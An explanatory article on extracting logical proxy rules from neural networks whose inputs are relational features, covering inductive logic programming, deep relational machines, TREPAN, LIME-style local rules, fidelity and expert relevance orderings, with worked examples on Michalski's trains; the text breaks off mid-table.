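# Learning logical rules as proxy explanations for neural networks with relational inputs, and which features such rules cannot express

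## What are relational features, and how does a neural network use them?

A relational feature is a true-or-false property of an object that depends on the object's parts and the relations among them. An example from chemistry is "this molecule contains two benzene rings that share atoms." Another, from a toy problem that researchers have used for decades, is "this train has a car that is short and closed." Some neural networks take the values of hundreds or thousands of such features as inputs. People can't easily work out the reasons for a prediction from such a network's weights, but each input has a readable definition in logic, so researchers have tried to imitate the network's predictions with logical rules that use the same inputs. They learn these rules by inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning that searches for logical clauses that account for examples.

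### Trains, cars and clauses

The toy problem is known as Michalski's trains. Around 1980 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski drew two groups of goods trains, one heading east and the other west, and asked for a rule that tells them apart by their cars and loads. The cars vary in length, shape, load and number of wheels, and are either "closed" (with a roof) or "open" (without one). The number of cars also varies, which makes the trains awkward for any program that expects a table with a fixed set of columns. One could add columns such as "length of the first car" and "roof of the first car", but a car in any position can satisfy a rule like "some car is short and closed".

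Logic handles this with relations and variables. Two small trains will do for all the examples to come. T1 has a short closed car and a long open car. T2 has a short open car and a long closed car. As logical facts:

```
has_car(t1, car1)    short(car1)    closed(car1)
has_car(t1, car2)    long(car2)     open(car2)
has_car(t2, car3)    short(car3)    open(car3)
has_car(t2, car4)    long(car4)     closed(car4)
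```

Here `has_car` is a relation between a train and a car, and `short` is a property, or one-place relation. Logicians call such symbols predicates. The facts belong to the background knowledge, a logic program containing everything the learner may assume about its objects. Background knowledge can also contain definitions. The doctoral thesis *Inclusion of Symbolic Domain-Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, 2022) gives the example `parent(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)`, or "X is a parent of Y if X is the father of Y". Its chemical experiments rely much more on definitions, because the raw data list only atoms and bonds. About 100 predicates build on these to describe rings, functional groups and structures made of several rings.

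A formula of this kind is a clause. The arrow means "if" and a comma means "and". The part to the left of the arrow is the head and the part to the right is the body; a clause with exactly one statement in its head is a definite clause. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. Here is a clause about trains:

```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)
```

The two variables do different work. X stands for any train at all. Y appears only in the body, and there it means "there is a Y such that". So the clause as a whole means: for every train X, p is true of X if there is a car Y such that X has Y, Y is short and Y is closed. Because the same Y stands in both conditions, one car has to meet both. A second variable loosens this:

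```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), has_car(X, Z), closed(Z)
```

Now X needs a short car and a closed car, which may be the same car. Both T1 and T2 meet the second clause, but only T1 meets the first.

A clause that defines a relational feature in this way is called its feature definition. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for computing the feature's value for each train. The train's name, say t1, replaces X, and the value is 1 if p(t1) follows logically from the background knowledge together with the clause, and 0 otherwise. Assigning 0 in all other cases amounts to what logic programmers call the closed-world assumption, that anything that can't be derived counts as false. No fact above makes car3 closed, so car3 counts as not closed without a separate record.

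Five features of the two trains, with their values:

| Feature | In words | Body of the feature definition | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | has a short car | `has_car(X, Y), short(Y)` | 1 | 1 |
| F2 | has a closed car | `has_car(X, Y), closed(Y)` | 1 | 1 |
| F3 | has a long car | `has_car(X, Y), long(Y)` | 1 | 1 |
| F4 | has an open car | `has_car(X, Y), open(Y)` | 1 | 1 |
| F5 | has a car that is both short and closed | `has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)` | 1 | 0 |

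The trains have the same values for F1 to F4 but different values for F5. T2 has a short car and a closed car, but they are different cars.

### Learning clauses from examples

ILP starts from background knowledge B, some positive examples and, usually, some negative ones. B alone does not account for the positive examples. The task is to find a set of clauses H such that B and H together entail every positive example without contradicting the negative ones. Suppose T1 is eastbound and T2 is not. The clause `eastbound(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y)` fails because it classifies both trains as eastbound. Adding the condition `closed(Y)` makes the clause cover T1 but not T2.

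Adding that condition made the clause more specific, and ILP programs use this ordering from general to specific when they search. The usual test for whether one clause is at least as general as another is subsumption, which goes back to Gordon Plotkin's work around 1970. The test treats each clause as a set containing its head and its conditions. Clause C subsumes clause D if replacing variables in C can make everything in C also occur in D. C is then at least as general as D. The clause with `short(Y)` alone subsumes the clause with `short(Y), closed(Y)`, but not the reverse. If C subsumes D, then D follows logically from C. The converse does not always hold, so subsumption only approximates logical consequence, but a program can check it reasonably efficiently.

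### From an object to a feature vector

The network is a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of deep neural network. It takes a fixed-length list of numbers. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple function, commonly max(0, z). The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The last layer turns its sums into a probability for each class, such as "eastbound" and "westbound". Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that these probabilities come closer to the right answers on the training examples.

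A perceptron of this kind has no place for a train with an arbitrary number of cars. Propositionalisation closes the gap. Fix a list of relational features F1, F2, ..., Fd, work out each one for the object x, and write the answers in order:

FV(x) = (F1(x), F2(x), ..., Fd(x))

The result is the feature vector of x, a string of d zeros and ones. With the five features in the table, T1 becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and T2 becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Every train gets a vector of the same length, however many cars it has. The name comes from propositional logic, which deals with whole statements that are true or false and has no variables for objects and their parts. Here, variables appear only in the feature definitions, which are evaluated before the network runs, and the network receives only the vector.

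Researchers were building relational features with inductive logic programming (ILP) before deep learning. They have used these features in regression, decision trees, support vector machines and topic models, usually by constructing the features first and then training an ordinary learner on them. Adding ILP-built features to an existing set usually improved predictions markedly.

### Deep relational machines

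A deep relational machine (DRM) is a multilayer perceptron whose inputs are the values of relational features. To classify a new object, a program computes the object's feature vector from the feature definitions and the background knowledge, then runs the trained network on that vector. An input of 1 therefore means that a particular conjunction of relations holds for the object. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019) build their explanations on this in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, and note that the explanations also apply to any other opaque predictor that uses such feature vectors.

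DRMs are attractive mainly in the sciences, where data are scarce and much is already known. For example, a chemist designing a drug knows what a benzene ring is. Making a network learn the concept again from a few hundred molecules would be wasteful, and it may fail for lack of data.

Lodhi introduced the deep relational machine in 2013. In that version, an ILP program chose the features by learning clauses from the labelled examples, and these clauses became the network's first layer. The 2020 survey *Propositionalization and Embeddings* notes that propositionalisation yields a sparse table, mostly zeros, which did not suit the network as input. Features therefore had to be selected first, using measures such as information gain (how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the class).

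Later versions replace this selection with a random sample of features. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018), the earlier version of the 2019 paper, explains that the network would ideally receive every possible relational feature and training would determine which ones it used, since an input whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect. But there are far too many features for that, and sometimes infinitely many.

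There is little sign that using random features makes the networks less accurate. The 2019 paper reports accuracies on seven datasets of molecules, two of which allow a comparison with Lodhi's results. On the mutagenesis dataset, where the task is to predict which compounds cause mutations, the network with random features reached 91% and Lodhi's reached 90%. On a toxicity dataset, the figures were 70% and 66%. Two datasets are too few for a statistical test, and Srinivasan and colleagues did not attempt one. They also compared the network with two other methods from the ILP literature on all seven datasets, and it was more accurate than both on six of them.

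Dash ran a much larger trial, with 73 datasets on the growth of tumour cells and roughly 220,000 compounds. He compared DRMs whose features could use all the chemical background knowledge with DRMs whose features could mention only bonds between atoms. The first kind predicted better on 71 of the 73 datasets. Because both kinds had relational inputs, the trial shows the value of the chemical definitions, but not how a deep network without relational features would have performed.

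### Drawing features at random

The drawing procedure takes as input the examples, the background knowledge, a limit on depth and a limit on the number of draws. Each round starts by picking one training example at random, with replacement.

The program then builds the most specific clause for that example, also called its bottom clause. Stephen Muggleton devised the construction in the 1990s. It collects everything that the background knowledge implies about the example and makes each item a condition. For T1, with variables in place of the names, the result is:

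```
p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y),
       has_car(X, Z), long(Z), open(Z)
```

With richer background knowledge, the clause can become enormous or even infinite, which is why depth is limited. An object's depth is the number of steps through the relations needed to reach it from the example. The train has depth 0 and its cars have depth 1. If the background knowledge also described loads as objects, a car's load would have depth 2. Dash gives an example in which Henry is the father of Jane, and Jane is the mother of John and Alice. If the clause starts from Henry and the limit is 1, its only conditions are that Henry is Jane's father and that he is her parent. A limit of 2 adds four conditions stating that Jane is the mother of John, the mother of Alice, a parent of John and a parent of Alice.

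Next, the program picks a random subset of the conditions. (A related technique, bottom-clause propositionalisation, uses the conditions of such clauses directly as inputs.) The clause for T1 has six conditions and so 2⁶ = 64 subsets, but many of them make no sense as features. For example, `short(Y)` alone does not connect Y to the train. Mode declarations, which specify how variables may link conditions, rule these subsets out. For T1, that leaves 24 non-empty subsets, including F1 to F5. The program may also cap the number of conditions. In one set of experiments, Dash allowed at most three, which admits F5 but excludes the looser, two-variable feature "has a short car and a closed car".

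Drawing features from real examples excludes many nonsensical ones. For example, "has a car that is both open and closed" is a well-formed clause, but no train has such a car, so no bottom clause contains both conditions on one variable and the program can never draw it. Srinivasan and colleagues call a clause relevant if its conditions come from the bottom clause of at least one example. T1 can yield F5 but T2 cannot, because T2's bottom clause has `short(Y), open(Y)` for one car and `long(Z), closed(Z)` for the other. If the program picks T2, the closest feature it can draw is the two-variable one.

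The last step removes duplicates. The program rejects a new clause if it has the same length as one already kept and each subsumes the other. "Has a car that is short and closed" and "has a car that is closed and short" are the same feature, and so are two clauses that differ only in the names of their variables. The test misses some duplicates. "Has a car Y and a car Z" is true of exactly the same trains as "has a car Y", because Y and Z may be the same car. The two clauses subsume each other, but the program keeps both because their lengths differ. Srinivasan and colleagues accept such errors in exchange for a quick test. A redundant input makes the network somewhat less efficient but has little other effect.

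A clause that passes becomes a feature definition, and the program starts again with another random example until it reaches its limit on draws. The 2019 experiments allowed at most 10,000 draws, which gave the networks between about 200 and 7,100 inputs, depending on the dataset.

Dash also tried a version of random sampling that favours useful features. It scores each candidate by how strongly it is associated with the positive class, and counts any feature in the upper half of the scores as good enough. Five draws therefore have a better than 95% chance of including one. Networks with few inputs predicted better with features chosen this way than with purely random ones. Beyond about 3,500 inputs, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Dash suggests this may be because a random sample of that size is varied enough for the hidden layers to build good features of their own.

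## How is a logical rule learned from the network's predictions?

Researchers can get rules out of a trained network in two ways. They can translate its weights into rules, aiming for rules that compute exactly the same function. Or they can build a proxy without using the weights, by running the network on many inputs, recording its predictions, and training a second, readable model to reproduce them.

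Srinivasan and colleagues point out in the 2018 version of their paper that rules that replicate a network exactly may be no easier to understand than the network itself. Rules that only approximate the network are easier to read, but they may not match its predictions on some inputs because the available predicates aren't adequate. Both problems get worse as networks gain layers and inputs.

The readable model can be a decision tree, a weighted sum or a set of clauses. ILP programs can learn the clauses. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), for example, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues apply ILP to networks that have already learned people's preferences.

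### One proxy for the whole network

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced the program TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Its proxy for the network is a decision tree, a flow chart of tests on the inputs. Each outcome leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives a class. Programs such as C4.5 learn these trees from examples whose classes are known. TREPAN instead uses the network's prediction as each example's class. It can also generate new examples, because the network will classify any input vector.

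New examples help most deep in the tree. Few training examples may satisfy all the tests on the way to a low branch, so an ordinary program has little to go on when it picks the next test there. TREPAN generates more vectors that satisfy those tests. It fills in the remaining inputs at random, using the frequencies in the training data, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test. To decide where to extend the tree next, it looks for the node n with the highest value of

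reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all examples that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those examples on which the tree and the network agree. The tree therefore grows first at the node where an extra test could remove the most disagreement.

A TREPAN test can also check whether enough conditions hold, such as "at least two of these three". A network adds up weighted inputs, and such a test can approximate that sum more compactly than a list of conjunctions. Craven and Shavlik had earlier found that programs limited to conjunctions typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

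They tried TREPAN on four tasks with non-relational inputs and limited each tree to 15 tests. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of test examples that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the percentage on which the TREPAN tree and the network predict the same class, whether or not it is correct.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
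| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (a kind of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The promoter tree's accuracy was also higher than its fidelity, meaning that it gave the correct class more often than it gave the network's class. It must therefore have been right on some examples where the network was wrong. Those predictions are useful for classification, but they are errors when the tree is used to explain the network.

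In *Faithful to What?* (2025), by contrast, a linear proxy for a network that predicts medical insurance costs matched the network closely, with an agreement score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less accurately. A proxy's fidelity therefore doesn't show how well the proxy would predict on its own.

Fidelity also does not show that the proxy reaches its predictions in the same way as the network. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses "external fidelity" for agreement between predictions and "internal fidelity" for agreement between the decision processes. Internal fidelity is hard to measure, but it can be partly checked by ranking the inputs by their importance in each model and correlating the two rankings. All the fidelity figures for proxy rules below measure external fidelity.

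Global proxies can be long. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) presents a method for a simple type of network that classifies the nodes of a graph. On Cora, a standard test graph of scientific papers linked by citations, the method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while a rival method reached 78.6% with 318. On another graph, PubMed, the new method reached 99.9% fidelity with 31 rules. So some networks have a fairly compact global proxy, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

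### Relational rules from the CILP++ network

TREPAN's inputs, such as a patient's blood pressure, were meaningful on their own. With relational inputs, a rule extractor can return a good rule over the inputs that still has no clear meaning as a statement about objects and their parts.

França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013) ran into this problem with CILP++, the system they present in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*. CILP++ gives a network the individual conditions of bottom clauses as inputs. On seven datasets its accuracy was comparable to that of Aleph, a leading ILP program, and it generally ran faster. To get readable rules, the researchers suggested either running C4.5 on the same inputs, which gives rules about the data rather than the network, or using an extraction algorithm from an earlier system. D'Avila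 Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, had reported very high fidelity for rules extracted from networks with ordinary inputs.

The trouble lay in the inputs themselves. França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2015), in *Neural Relational Learning Through Semi-Propositionalization of Bottom Clauses*, illustrate it with this clause about family relations:

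```
motherInLaw(A, B) ← parent(A, C), wife(C, B),
                    wife(A, D), brother(B, D)
```

CILP++ would turn the four conditions into four separate inputs. On its own, `wife(C, B)` means only that B has a wife. Only the C in another input, `parent(A, C)`, identifies her as A's child. The network receives just ones and zeros, which don't show that the two inputs share a variable, so a rule extracted from the network doesn't show it either.

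Their remedy is to keep together all conditions that share a variable other than A and B. The clause then yields two inputs. L1 combines the two conditions that contain C, and L2 combines the two that contain D.

L1 means "A is a parent of B's wife" in any rule that uses it. On three of four datasets about drugs for Alzheimer's disease, the regrouping raised the network's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and on the fourth it left accuracy almost unchanged. The gains are smaller than the spread between test rounds with the original inputs, so they may be due to chance. The number of inputs fell on all four, most sharply from 856 to 567. These results show that CILP++ can use readable inputs without a clear loss of accuracy. They don't measure the fidelity of any extracted rules, because França and colleagues left extraction with TREPAN as the next step. That December, they presented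 work on extraction, *Relational Knowledge Extraction from Neural Networks* (Franca, d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha, 2015), at a workshop on combining neural and symbolic methods.

A deep relational machine avoids the problem because each input has its own complete feature definition, so a rule over the inputs is also a statement about the object. The remaining difficulty is size, since there may be no short set of rules that matches the predictions of a network with thousands of inputs for every object.

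### A proxy for one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which keeps the proxy small by explaining one prediction at a time. LIME builds a simple model only when someone wants an explanation, and the model has to match the network only on the instance in question and similar instances. A readable proxy may exist for each small region even if none exists for the whole network.

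LIME generates the similar instances at random. It then chooses the model that minimises the sum of its disagreement with the network and a penalty for complexity. To get a picture of the whole network, a person can read the explanations for several instances. LIME can select a fixed number of varied instances that together cover the important features.

Srinivasan and colleagues took over the local approach in 2019 but replaced LIME's simple models with logical rules over relational features. A proxy rule is a clause whose conditions are some of the network's inputs and whose conclusion is the predicted class, for example:

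```
Class(X, East) ← F1(X), F2(X)
```

Let c be the class that a network N predicts for an object a. Finding a proxy rule takes five steps.

1. Compute the feature vector FV(a) and list the active features, meaning those with value 1.
2. Make every active feature a condition. The result is the most specific proxy rule for a, and it plays the same part here as the bottom clause did in drawing features.
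3. Collect the neighbours of a, which are the objects whose feature vectors differ from FV(a) by no more than a chosen distance ε.
4. Run the network on each neighbour and record the predicted class.
5. Search the rules that use a non-empty subset of the active features, and keep those that agree best with the recorded predictions.

The first two steps guarantee that every candidate covers a. All the conditions of the most specific rule are true of a, so the conditions left after the search drops some are also true of a. Each shorter rule subsumes the most specific one.

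With k active features there are 2ᵏ − 1 candidate rules, one for each non-empty subset. For one compound in the carcinogenicity data, about 400 of the network's roughly 2,000 inputs were active, so checking every subset was infeasible. Srinivasan and colleagues instead used a beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each stage (five in their case) and continues the search from those. A beam search is fast but can miss the best rule, for instance when two conditions are useful only together.

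The score is fidelity. In symbols, the neighbourhood of a is

Nbd(a) = {x : Dist(FV(a), FV(x)) ≤ ε}

and the network's predictions split it in two. E⁺(a) contains the neighbours for which the network predicts c, and E⁻(a) contains the rest. For a rule H, let AgreePos(H) be the members of E⁺(a) that H also assigns to c, and let AgreeNeg(H) be the members of E⁻(a) that H does not assign to c. Then

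Fidelity(H) = ( |AgreePos(H)| + |AgreeNeg(H)| ) / ( |E⁺(a)| + |E⁻(a)| )

where the vertical bars mean "the number of objects in". A rule with fidelity 1 is locally consistent, because it agrees with the network on the whole neighbourhood. The true classes of the objects don't appear anywhere in the formula. A network can be wrong about most of a neighbourhood and still have a rule with fidelity 1 there.

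### The least general generalisation

Sometimes a locally consistent rule can be found without a search. The least general generalisation (Lgg) of two clauses is the most specific clause that subsumes both. For proxy rules, it is easy to compute by keeping the conditions the rules share and replacing the objects' names with a variable.

Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with two trains, t1 and t2, that the network classifies as eastbound. Features F1, F2 and F3 are true of t1, and only F1 and F2 are true of t2. The most specific rules are:

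```
Class(t1, East) ← F1(t1), F2(t1), F3(t1)
Class(t2, East) ← F1(t2), F2(t2)
```

Their Lgg is `Class(X, East) ← F1(X), F2(X)`, which covers both trains.

That example has no neighbours in E⁻. When an example does have some, the Lgg of all the rules for E⁺ gives a quick test of whether a single rule can be locally consistent. A proxy rule that covers every member of E⁺ can use only features active in all of them, and the Lgg uses every such feature, so it is the narrowest single rule that covers all of E⁺. If the Lgg also covers a member of E⁻, so does every other rule that covers all of E⁺, and no single rule is locally consistent.

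### An example with four inputs

Let f1, f2, f3 and f4 be a train's values for four features: it has a short car, a closed car, a long car and an open car. Suppose a very small network predicts East when

2f1 + 2f2 + f3 − f4 > 3

and West otherwise. The train to explain has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). It could be a train with one short closed car and one long closed car. The sum is 2 + 2 + 1 − 0 = 5, so the network predicts East.

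The active features are f1, f2 and f3, so the most specific rule is "East if f1, f2 and f3", and there are 2³ − 1 = 7 candidates. The neighbours are the five vectors that differ from the train's vector in at most one input, including the train's own vector. The table compares three candidates with the network. A rule that doesn't apply to a vector counts as predicting West, and an asterisk marks each disagreement with the network.

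| Vector | Sum | Network | "f1 and f2" | "f1, f2 and f3" | "f1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 5 | East | East | East | East |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | West | West | West | West |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | West | West | West | East* |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | East | East | West* | East |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | East | East | East | East |
| Fidelity | | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

E⁺ has three members and E⁻ has two. For the rule "f1", the formula gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5. This rule is too general because it also covers a vector for which the network predicts West. The rule "f1, f2 and f3" is too specific and misses a vector for which the network predicts East. The rule "f1 and f2" scores highest. Of the other four candidates, "f2" scores 4 of 5, "f1 and f3" and "f2 and f3" each score 3 of 5, and "f3" scores 2 of 5.

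The Lgg gives the same rule. The three vectors in E⁺ have the active features {f1, f2, f3}, {f1, f2} and {f1, f2, f3, f4}. Only f1 and f2 occur in all three sets, so the Lgg is "f1 and f2", which covers neither member of E⁻.

Four inputs allow 2⁴ = 16 vectors, few enough to check them all. The rule "f1 and f2" has a local fidelity of 5/5 and a global fidelity of 15/16. It fails only at (1, 1, 0, 1), where the sum is 2 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 3 and the network predicts West. The rule "f1, f2 and f3", which did worse locally, also agrees with the network on 15 vectors, failing only at (1, 1, 0, 0). The rule "f1" agrees on 11.

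Adding more rules of the same kind wouldn't fix the error. These rules can require a feature to be true but can't require it to be false, so any rule that covers (1, 1, 0, 0) also covers (1, 1, 0, 1). The network predicts East for the first and West for the second. An exact match needs two rules, "f1, f2 and f3" and "f1, f2 and not f4". The procedure never considers the condition "not f4", because it builds rules only from features that are true of the instance.

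### Which neighbours, and how many

The choice of ε affects which rule scores highest. If ε is 0, the only neighbour is the train itself and all seven candidates score 1 of 1. If ε is 1, "f1 and f2" alone has the highest score. If ε is 2, the neighbourhood has 11 vectors, including (1, 1, 0, 1), and "f1 and f2" ties with "f1, f2 and f3" at 10 of 11. The Lgg test shows that no single rule can reach 11. If ε is 4, the neighbourhood contains every vector, so local fidelity is the same as global fidelity.

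The score also depends on which instance is being explained. For a train with the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), which differs from the first in one input, the network again predicts East. The best rule is still "f1 and f2", but it scores only 4 of 5 because (1, 1, 0, 1) is now an immediate neighbour.

All these counts treat every string of zeros and ones as a possible neighbour, which is doubtful for relational features. If every train has a car, and every car is either short or long and either closed or open, then seven of the 16 vectors describe impossible trains. One of them is (1, 0, 1, 0), which describes a train that has cars but no closed car and no open car. Without that vector, "f1" scores 4 of 4 in the first neighbourhood, the same as "f1 and f2", so the remaining neighbours give no evidence that the closed car mattered.

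Whether to count such a vector depends on the purpose of the explanation. The network's prediction for (1, 0, 1, 0) matters to someone who wants to know what function the network computes, but not to someone who only wants to know how it treats trains. TREPAN would generate impossible vectors like this one because it draws each input separately, ignoring most of the connections between inputs.

Srinivasan and colleagues took the neighbours of each test compound only from the training data, so that every explanation would rest on data the network had learned from. They also note that random generation would be difficult in chemistry, where the neighbours have to be real molecules. They used the Hamming distance, which is the number of inputs on which two vectors differ, with limits of 5 and 10. They avoided Euclidean distance because it is unreliable with many dimensions. For vectors of zeros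 and ones, however, both distances give the same nearest objects, since the Euclidean distance is the square root of the Hamming distance.

Real neighbours turned out to be scarce. The table gives averages, which Srinivasan and colleagues rounded up, for the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Network inputs (approx.) | Neighbours, limit 5 | Neighbours, limit 10 | Conditions in rule, limit 5 | Conditions in rule, limit 10 |
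|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 7,100 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Carcinogenicity | 5,400 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| DssTox (toxicity) | 200 | 19 | 83 | 3 | 4 |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 2,200 | 9 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Alzheimer's, choline | 2,500 | 14 | 53 | 2 | 3 |
| Alzheimer's, scop | 2,400 | 8 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Alzheimer's, toxic | 2,300 | 12 | 42 | 2 | 3 |

Part of the reason is the size of the datasets, which range from a few hundred compounds to a few thousand. The number of inputs probably matters too, since two compounds have far more chances to differ on 7,100 features than on 200. DssTox, which has by far the fewest inputs, has the most neighbours.

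Hamming distance also depends on which features the random draw produced. If a ring structure occurs in the definitions of 50 inputs, losing that ring can change up to 50 values and exclude a similar molecule from the neighbourhood. Redundant inputs also distort the distance, because two inputs that always have the same value count a single difference twice. Srinivasan and colleagues warn against assuming that a limit of 5 admits only near-identical molecules, since a change in one input can mean the presence or absence of a substantial structure.

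Widening the limit to 10 adds neighbours that the rule must match. The rules became longer on five of the seven datasets, and fidelity fell on all seven. Fidelity is higher in smaller neighbourhoods partly because there are fewer neighbours to match. For example, a rule that agrees with the network on 80% of nearby compounds would still match all of three independently drawn neighbours about half the time, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. Three is the average number of neighbours for carcinogenicity at the narrower limit. Several different rules can easily get a perfect score on so few compounds, and fidelity then can't be used to choose between them.

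## How is one rule chosen from many, and how well have the chosen rules matched the network?

Rules normally tie on fidelity when an instance has few neighbours. One compound from the carcinogenicity data that Srinivasan and colleagues explained in 2019 had 397 active features. Suppose it had three neighbours within a Hamming distance of 5, about the average for that dataset. Each neighbour could lack at most five of those features, and the three together at most 15, so all four compounds would share at least 382.

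Adding any of those 382 conditions to a rule leaves its fidelity unchanged, because the extra condition excludes no neighbour. A rule that uses only the other 15 features therefore has at least 2³⁸² versions with the same fidelity. Preferring short rules doesn't single out one rule either. If the network predicts the same class for the compound and all three neighbours, each of the 382 features makes a one-condition rule with perfect fidelity.

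### Fidelity first, then relevance

Bayes' rule is a standard way to choose between hypotheses when the data can't decide. For a rule H, background knowledge B and data D (here, the neighbours and the network's predictions for them), it gives

log P(H | D, B) = log P(D | H, B) + log P(H | B) − log P(D | B)

The first term on the right is the log of the likelihood, which measures how well H fits the data. The second is the log of the prior, the probability of H before anyone looks at the data. The last term is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect the choice. When there is little data, many rules have similar likelihoods, and the choice depends mostly on the prior.

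LIME's penalty for complexity amounts to a prior that favours simple models. A common choice is 2^(−|H|), where |H| is the size of the rule, so each extra unit of size halves the prior. Srinivasan and colleagues doubted that such a formula would match an expert's view of which rules are relevant. It is also hard to see how an expert could assign a probability to every possible rule. A chemist can more easily say that the results of genetic tests matter more than the presence of a particular atom, so Srinivasan and colleagues used an ordering instead of probabilities.

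Each rule H has a label made up of its fidelity L and its relevance P. Rule H₂ ranks at least as high as H₁ if L₁ < L₂, or if L₁ = L₂ and P₂ is at least as high as P₁. Relevance therefore matters only when two rules have exactly the same fidelity. A rule with fidelity 0.95 ranks above one with fidelity 0.94, however relevant each rule's conditions are.

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method only "Bayes-like" because a full Bayesian calculation would let a strong prior outweigh a small difference in fit. They also considered ranking one rule above another only if it was at least as good on both fit and prior, but that usually leaves many pairs of rules unranked.

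Fidelity and likelihood can rank rules differently. In one model of noisy data that the 2019 paper adapts, the likelihood also depends on θ, the share of all instances that the rule covers. If the model allows no errors, each neighbour that the rule correctly covers multiplies the likelihood by 1/θ. For example, two rules might both correctly cover all three neighbours of a compound, while one covers a tenth of all compounds and the other covers half. Both have fidelity 1, but the narrower rule has the higher likelihood, by a ratio of 10³ to 2³, or 1,000 to 8. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the two measures rank a pair of rules the same way if both rules have the same θ and one matches at least as many neighbours as the other in both E⁺ and E⁻.

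### Turning expert judgements into an ordering

The use of relevance information comes from earlier work on ILP itself. Srinivasan, King and Bain (2003), in *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information*, tested whether an expert's ranking of the background predicates could help an ILP program search. They gave the program the most relevant predicates first and added the others in stages. The program then took substantially less time to find models about as accurate as those it learned with all the background knowledge. Adding the predicates in the expert's order also worked better than adding them in random order.

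In 2019, Srinivasan and colleagues used the same kind of ranking to choose between finished rules. The ordering has four parts:

1. The expert gives each predicate a level, with higher numbers for more relevant predicates.
2. The relevance of a feature is the interval from the lowest to the highest level among the predicates in its definition.
3. The relevance of a rule is the interval from the lowest to the highest level among all its features.
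4. Interval [c, d] ranks at least as high as [a, b] if a ≤ c and b ≤ d.

Two more features of trains will show how this breaks a tie. Let F6 be "has a car with three wheels" and F7 "has a car with a triangular load". F1 and F2 are still "has a short car" and "has a closed car". Suppose an expert puts wheels and loads at level 1, and length and roof at level 2. (`has_car` only connects the train to its cars, and the example gives it no level.)

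Now take an eastbound prediction for a train that has all four features. The train has three neighbours. Two of them also have all four features, and the network predicts East for both. The third has none of the four, and the network predicts West. These rules all match the network:

| Rule for East | Fidelity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| F1 and F2 | 3 of 3 | [2, 2] |
| F1 and F6 | 3 of 3 | [1, 2] |
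| F6 and F7 | 3 of 3 | [1, 1] |

The ordering selects "F1 and F2", but that rule ties with "F1" alone and "F2" alone, which also have fidelity 3 of 3 and relevance [2, 2]. With more levels, some rules can't be ranked against each other. For example, [1, 4] has a higher top than [2, 3] but a lower bottom.

An expert may also care more about a combination than about its parts. The background knowledge can then define a single predicate for the combination, such as "has a short closed car", and give it its own level above all the others. This can benefit a proxy rule only if one of the network's inputs uses that predicate.

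Ross King, who supplied the rankings, argued that rules using more relevant background knowledge are more probable. He said it also matters whether the predicates in a rule are related, since some learned rules "seem to mix apples and oranges together". But he suggested that the program may need such mixtures to approximate something that the available predicates can't easily express. A low relevance score can therefore be a sign of missing background knowledge rather than a bad rule.

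### Grouping conditions by folding

King's complaint about mixtures suggests separating the apples from the oranges. Here is a rule with four conditions:

```
Class(X, East) ← F1(X), F2(X), F6(X), F7(X)
```

Folding replaces a group of conditions with one new feature and adds a clause that defines it. Folding this rule twice gives:

```
Class(X, East) ← G1(X), G2(X)
G1(X) ← F1(X), F2(X)
G2(X) ← F6(X), F7(X)
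```

Srinivasan and colleagues call G1 and G2 invented features. The three clauses together are a structured explanation, and the original rule is an unstructured one. Unfolding recovers the original rule's four conditions by replacing `G1(X)` and `G2(X)` in the top clause with the conditions that define them.

The values for a few trains show why the grouping can't change the fidelity:

| F1, F2, F6, F7 | G1 | G2 | Structured rule | Original rule |
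|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | East | East |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | does not apply | does not apply |
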